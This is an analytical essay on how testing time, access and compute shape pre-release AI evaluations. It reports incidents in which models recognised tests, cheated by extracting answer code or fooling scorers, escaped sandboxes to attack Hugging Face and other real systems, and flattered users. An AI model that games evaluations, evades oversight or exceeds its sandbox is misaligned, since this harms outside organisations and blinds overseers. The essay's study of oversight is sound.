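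The system card doesn't quite establish that Anthropic rushed Apollo, though it looks that way. Anthropic doesn't state how long Apollo had access, whether Apollo asked for more time, or whether a request would have moved the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that its real window was shorter than the gap before launch, but the system card cited for that claim contains no such statement. The card shows that Apollo thought the useful experiments would take significant time and that Anthropic released the model without them.

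Both organisations deserve some credit for publishing an inconclusive result. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, many readers would have concluded that the model was safe.

UK AISI faced the same difficulty in its three working days but did publish findings. It saw no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but it was better at recognising tests. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI warned that this complicates its results, and that a model might sabotage research only very rarely or when sure it would not be caught.

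Apollo found that the model often talked about tests, which seems to conflict with UK AISI's figure of 2.3%. The two teams used different test scenarios, and Apollo's may have looked more artificial. With more time, one team could have tried the other's scenarios.

Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic notes that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own test results, though it did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. The company also left out 3 of the 40 tasks in a public cybersecurity benchmark because of infrastructure and timing constraints. The model solved nearly all the others, so the omission probably made no difference.

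### What testers can see and do

Besides the time testers have, Charnock and colleagues consider what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. They distinguish three depths of access to the model:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data.
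- White-box access lets testers inspect and change the model's internal states and design their own training methods.

The advantage of deeper access is easy to see with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

and a black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A grey-box tester who knows the wording of the answer can have the model calculate its probability directly, without waiting for it to appear. This only works for an answer the tester already suspects, so sampling is still necessary for surprises.

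Deeper access also helps with the problem that stopped Apollo, which is that a model can recognise when it is being evaluated. In its own tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition and examined how the model then behaved. An outside tester cannot do this without access to the model's internals, no matter how many weeks it has.

Information from the company can also save testers time. A tester who knows which tests the company has run, and how, doesn't have to spend the first week repeating them. If a model fails at a dangerous task, the instructions the company gave it may show whether it lacks the ability or was told to refuse.

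Charnock and colleagues based their scheme on existing research, company practice and discussions with experts, and did not run an experiment comparing a week of deep access with a month of shallow access. They think time remains a constraint, because testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious vulnerabilities but cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deep access also carries security risks, because testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do.

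CAISI's week with Opus 4.6 shows how much a well-equipped tester can do in a short time. Working with other parts of the US government, it ran hundreds of cybersecurity challenges, watched specialists use the model on real tasks, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in existing software. Few private testers have comparable staff or computing budgets.

Developers can give outside testers extensive access when no launch is involved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They evidently do not consider such access too dangerous to grant.

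### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators who would work inside their companies during development, with access like an employee's. These evaluators could start testing before a model was nearly finished.

This would address a basic weakness of testing just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before any release window opens. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine through access to the model alone. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. However, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports its point, since the attack happened during internal testing.

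Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

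Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with different publication rights:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | more information | no approval, but Anthropic can redact | none named |
| 3 | like an employee's | similar to level 2 | METR |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

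Publication had been in dispute. Reuters had reported earlier in the week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. The agreement evidently doesn't cover all of METR's work there, since Anthropic had much broader redaction rights over METR's study of its research pace, published three weeks later.

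Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's agreement provides for six people to work for four months and produce two reports. That is much more time than Apollo could have had with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said they fulfilled the voluntary accord that AI companies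 signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the accord called for less. OpenAI also described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still expand access.

Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which it wrote before signing with OpenAI, that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses access and resources. As for influence, the terms CNA reports give METR the right to publish its findings but no power to delay a release.

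## What additional testing time finds

The cost of giving testers one week instead of four depends on what they would have found in the other three. Since 1979, software engineers have estimated this with a formula by Goel and Okumoto for the number of faults a team can expect to find by day t:

faults found = a(1 − e^(−bt))

*Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) assumes that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden. The formula is dm/dt = b(a − m), where m is the number of faults found so far, a is the number the team would eventually find if it never stopped testing, and b is the daily rate at which it finds each one. Testers therefore find the most faults at the start and slightly fewer each day.

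Suppose an AI model has 20 faults and b is 0.1 per day. Both numbers are invented, as are all the costs in the next few paragraphs.

| Days of testing | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

Seven days find half of the faults, the next 13 days find about seven more, and the 20 days after that find only two.

### When to stop testing

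On day t, testers find faults at a rate of a × b × e^(−bt) per day. Let h be the extra cost of meeting a fault after launch instead of during testing, including harm to outsiders, and let c be the cost of one more day of testing and delay. Another day is worthwhile as long as

h × a × b × e^(−bt) > c

The best release date is the day when the two sides are equal:

t = (1/b) × ln(a × b × h / c)

If c is 1, h measures the harm from a missed fault in days of delay:

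| Harm per missed fault | Best release day | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 100 | 53 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 0.01 |

Each tenfold increase in harm adds 23 days of testing, because the release date grows with the logarithm of the harm. With these numbers, a seven-day window is right only if a missed fault does about as much damage as one day's delay. A fault that does a thousand times as much damage justifies only about 11 times as much testing.

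The result also depends on who bears the harm from faults. A company that bears a tenth of the harm its faults cause will release 23 days earlier than would be best for everyone. If the harm it bears is small enough, the best choice under the formula is to release at once. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes the same extreme in Goel and Okumoto's own release policy, under which it is best not to test at all when testing or delay is very expensive.

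### Where AI breaks the assumptions

According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the formula assumes that each hidden fault is equally easy to find at every moment and that the team repairs it instantly and perfectly. Neither assumption fits AI well. A developer repairs a model by training it further or changing the filters around it, and either can weaken something that worked before. Training may also continue during testing, so the released version may have different faults from the one tested.

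How quickly testers find a fault also depends on elicitation. A team may spend its first days getting the model's tools to work and learning which prompts suit it, and find very little. Software engineers have a variant of the formula for testers who become more efficient as they go, which *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) gives as

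faults found = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

With the same 20 faults and the same b, testers now find 3 faults in seven days and 12 in 20 days. Cutting the window from 20 days to seven therefore misses about three-quarters of the faults they would have found, compared with about two-fifths under the original formula. If testing a new model starts this slowly, short windows miss a much larger share of faults than the original curve suggests.

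Faults also differ in how hard they are to find. If b is 0.01 for a rare but serious fault, testers have a 7% chance of finding it in seven days and an 18% chance in 20. The release formula is very sensitive to how much harm such a fault would do. If there is only one, it justifies no testing when its harm equals 100 days of delay, but 230 days of testing when its harm equals 1,000. The formula is therefore little help to a developer that doesn't know how harmful the fault would be.

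### Larger computing budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly varied one kind of testing effort, the computing budget for each attempt at a task. The budget is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right.

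| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens, at most | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

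The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. The usual budget for HealthBench is tiny, but a much larger one still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it covers only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These scores are also somewhat generous. On most of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, but a real user may not know which one to trust. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually check whether an attack worked.

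AISI's cyber results give more reason to worry about rushed testing. *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across the cyber and software tasks AISI studied, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

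The token limit also changes how capable the best models appear. With 2.5 million tokens per task, they could complete cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI wrote in May 2026 that the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in this measure is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A developer that keeps its old budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than it did the last.

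Larger token budgets take longer to use if access is limited. AISI runs each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite five times. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a full evaluation needs at most 0.9 billion tokens, while at 50 million it needs up to 17.8 billion. Under a hypothetical limit of one billion tokens a day, a tester could finish the smaller evaluation in a day, but the larger one could take almost 18. Raising the limit would help this tester as much as extending the testing window.

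### Better tools and later checkpoints

By contrast, METR (2026) found that raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million per task barely changed the preliminary time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR was testing whether models would reach longer time horizons in Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models, than in its own software, which it has not optimised for any one company's models.

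The commercial tools made little difference either. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each tool beat METR's own software. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex in 14.5% with GPT-5. METR suggests this is because companies design these tools for people who check in on the work, while its tests run without human involvement.

The two institutes' results can be reconciled. METR began with a budget more than three times AISI's lower limit, and its tasks mostly involve software, where McFadyen and colleagues also found little gain above budgets of that size. Opus 4.5 is also older than the models that gained the most in AISI's tests. Extra effort probably has a large effect only when the original budget was small.

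An older experiment measured the developer's contribution to a model's performance separately from the tester's. METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, research questions and system administration. The model succeeded on about 5% of them before post-training. OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on about 30% with the same basic software around it. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

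A tester who received only the raw model would therefore have missed far more than one who received the finished model and did little elicitation. METR warns that its estimate of the gain from the raw to the finished model may be too high, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Its estimate of the gain from elicitation may be too low, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface and did not focus on dangerous abilities. Other tools have had larger effects. On a public software benchmark in late 2024, the best outside tools raised average success by almost 40% over a minimal set-up, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though the gap later narrowed.

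Testers can usually show that a model has an ability much sooner than they can show that it lacks one. After testing o1-preview for six days, METR found that it did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities.

A model's capabilities can change substantially between checkpoints, even when it already looks finished. AISI tested one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, according to McFadyen and colleagues. The earlier one had failed the second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, as The Decoder reported in its account of the GPT-5.5 tests. If AISI had tested only the earlier checkpoint, it would have underestimated the newer one's capabilities. Later checkpoints do not always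 change the findings, and AISI's main conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final version too.

### How long safeguards hold out

AISI also measures how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. They have succeeded with every system AISI has tested, but the work is taking longer. AISI found that defeating safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as long on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. Getting past the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, took six hours.

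These times are short enough that even a hurried tester has a good chance of finding a first weakness. Repairs are harder to fit into a short testing period, because each time the developer fixes a weakness, the testers have to start again on the new version. One week may allow only a few such rounds.

Better safeguards will also make short tests less informative. Suppose safeguards that now take an expert an average of seven hours to defeat improve 40-fold again, to an average of 280 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one expert working a 40-hour week would have only a 13% chance of defeating them (1 − e^(−40/280)). A week without success would then be weak evidence of how strong the safeguards are, because it would be likely whether they took an average of 280 hours to defeat or 2,800.

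### When the model cheats on the test

More testing time is most useful when the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Cheating made this difficult in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

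METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

None of these rules works well, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key instead of doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

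Another month of running the same tasks would have narrowed the intervals but not settled which rule to use. The more the model cheats, the fewer honest attempts each extra day adds. METR could use extra time to write tasks that are harder to cheat on, or to try different instructions, which it thinks can affect how often a model cheats. This work takes longer than repeating a test, but testers can do much of it before they receive the model.

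METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement is reasonable, but this approach would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend. Cheating in evaluations is also common. In July 2026, AISI reported it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

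Tests of behaviour face a similar difficulty when models recognise that they are being tested. In the earlier hypothetical example, testers find a fault at a rate of 0.1 per day. If the model recognises 80% of the relevant tests and behaves well in those, the rate falls to 0.02 per day, and the chance of finding the fault in 20 days falls from 86% to 33%. Testing for 100 days would restore the original chance. If the model recognises every relevant test, the rate is zero and more time would not help, though more realistic tests might.

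METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring had caught relevant incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. A later model that misbehaves much less may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testers cannot tell which is true in a traditional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

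AISI is also running out of tests that are hard enough. In May 2026, the best-performing models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with the lower token limit. Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber benchmark would require his team to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

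### Whether automation can keep up

Automation lets a team run more tests per day, which raises b in the fault formula. If b doubles to 0.2 and each missed fault does as much harm as 10 days of delay, the best release date moves from day 30 to day 18, and the number of faults left at release falls from 1 to 0.5. A developer with better tools can thus release earlier and more safely, as long as the tools find the faults that matter.

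Some tools already do part of this work. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, simulates adversarial scenarios over several turns of conversation to bring out bad behaviour. AISI's optstop ends a test once its result is precise or stable enough and uses the remaining computing power where results are still uncertain. People still have to check whether a success was genuine, and AISI's Transect helps them follow what an agent did in a long test.

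Automation may also speed up repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to fix ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, leaking private information and complying with jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate program. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

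Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to make superficial fixes difficult. Each failure had three to five safety benchmarks, and a method got no overall credit unless it improved all of them. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

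For comparison, 28 human safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

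The experiment closest to a real release used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and reached 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sixty hours fits in a one-week testing window, so a developer might be able to find a known kind of problem, fix it and test again without delaying the launch.

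The result may overstate how well the solution would work in real use, because the agent chose its best solution using the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to score it. The early checkpoint had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

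Monitoring also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score; in others, it tried to hide forbidden training data from the reviewing program. None of the methods the paper reported as its best came from cheating. However, the agents did not try hard to conceal their cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluations.

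A larger limitation is that people had already identified the failures and built benchmarks for them. Suppose that 15 of the 20 invented faults are familiar, with b at 0.1, and the other five are unfamiliar, with b at 0.01. Without automation, testers find about eight faults in seven days. If automation makes them ten times faster at finding the familiar faults only, in seven days they find all 15 of those and, on average, 0.3 of the others. Extending the test to 20 days adds, on average, less than one more fault. At that point, the developer would do better to have people look for new kinds of failure than to keep running the automated tests.

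*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could make developers overconfident. Much of this research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if AI agents are not sabotaging the work, they may make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A safety assessment that combines their results may then look convincing but be wrong, in which case the developer would release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this danger by choosing failures with measurable results, but for the same reason their success is weak evidence about harder ones.

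Some failures will be slow to study even with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect that harder ones may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and may take many such runs to measure. With more computers, testers can do these runs at the same time, but each run still takes days. If a failure appears on the fifth day of an agent's work, testers with a seven-day window could see it once, but they would not have time to repair the model and check that the repair worked.

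## Failures after quick releases and during testing

Few of the best-known failures are faults that another week or two of testing would have exposed, which suggests that too little testing time is not the main danger. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT even though some of its testers had doubts. In July 2025, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI praised Hitler after a change that the company says was unrelated to its language model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a safety test.

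### ChatGPT's flattery update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

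OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that determine which answers training reinforces. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

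The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned deliberate misuse, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

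Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The test results were good, however, and OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it responded quickly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

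OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The longer account on 2 May included those doubts, and so described a bad decision by people who had been warned as well as a training mistake.

Another month of the same tests would probably not have prevented the launch, because they didn't measure the problem. A few extra days might have prevented it, if someone had used them to find out what was bothering the testers and write a test for it. A critic of frequent releases could plausibly argue that a vague complaint is unlikely to delay an update when the next one is only weeks away, but OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline.

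OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier, and said it would explain the known limitations of small updates too.

Concern about flattery continued after the old version was restored. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* revisited the April update after The New York Times reported on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation from the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. The database dates the case to 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update. If the claim is true, the rollback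 reversed a sudden worsening but left an older problem in place.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code that prepares those posts for the model. Grok then made antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, removed the faulty code and published the new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

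xAI said the update had accidentally restored old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The company had already retired these instructions, so at least some of its staff had known about them. In the statement quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after it disabled the bot. The closeness of the dates makes it easy to blame the launch, but the offensive posts came first. The late system card for Grok 4 is a separate complaint.

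Musk's comments suggest that xAI's explanation was incomplete. On 4 July he had announced that Grok was significantly improved, so the code change was not the only recent change to Grok. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be partly right, since the old instructions could have triggered behaviour that the model had learned from its training data.

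If xAI's explanation is correct, longer testing of Grok 4 would have made no difference, because the fault was in the software around the chatbot. A more useful precaution would have been to run a few hundred recent posts through the updated bot and read the replies before the change went live, which would have taken only hours. If Musk is also right, a longer evaluation of the model might have revealed the problem but could not have fixed it quickly, since he expected the real improvement to come from xAI's next foundation model.

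xAI's first public response credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. Users certainly notice praise of Hitler faster than they notice most faults. But Grok publishes its replies, so the people who found the problem were also the people exposed to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

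In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It had turned off many of the usual safeguards, as is common in capability tests, and relied on sandboxes to keep the models off the internet, but the models escaped. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

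The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, caused most of the damage. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's safeguards played a smaller part.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment but carried on, while others refused to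 take part.

OpenAI had several warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
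| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity again | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the attack the next day |

When the tests resumed, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By the next day, agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

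A longer evaluation window would not have prevented this attack, and could have made it worse by giving the agents more time. A longer break after 5 July might well have prevented it, if OpenAI had used the time to work out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly two days after the tests resumed. It may have rushed to resume them because of the launch, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

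OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors in use at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

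The rapid pace of capability gains probably did contribute, however. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. A containment system that is good enough for one generation of models may not hold the next, and this would be a problem even if OpenAI released only one model a year.

The evidence about the agents is better than the evidence about OpenAI's staff. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, but there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or most of the earlier warnings, so the history of missed warnings comes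 from OpenAI itself, though it is fairly credible because it is so unflattering.

OpenAI now requires monitoring when it tests models that can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also paused some training.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

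OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its test records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest case was in April.

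Anthropic's incidents had a much simpler cause than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it. A newer internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

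Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. With the connection open, doubling the number of tests would have roughly doubled the expected number of break-ins. Checking the connection before the first run would have prevented them all. Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have checked it, and that either could have read the test logs more carefully.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. In March 2026, during ordinary work inside the company, advice from an internal AI agent allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it, according to the entry Atherton lists.

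None of these incidents depended on a public launch. After the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. This is right about models that can attack other computers, because a company can endanger outsiders with such a model even while delaying its release. The claim is too broad if it covers every kind of harm, since a model that flatters people does little damage until many people use it.

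### How soon the companies noticed

The companies discovered the public failures much sooner than the ones that happened during testing:

| Case | From first harm to discovery by the company | From discovery to containment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | about 3 days | a partial fix that night, full rollback about 2 days later |
| Grok | less than 16 hours | within the same 16 hours |
| Hugging Face attack | 8 days | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day and shut down the research model 6 days later |
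| Anthropic's incidents | about 3 months for the earliest | the same day |

ChatGPT and Grok had millions of users who could see that something was wrong. No member of the public was watching the tests, and the companies had not set up monitoring that would have caught the problems instead. OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to its own agents three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

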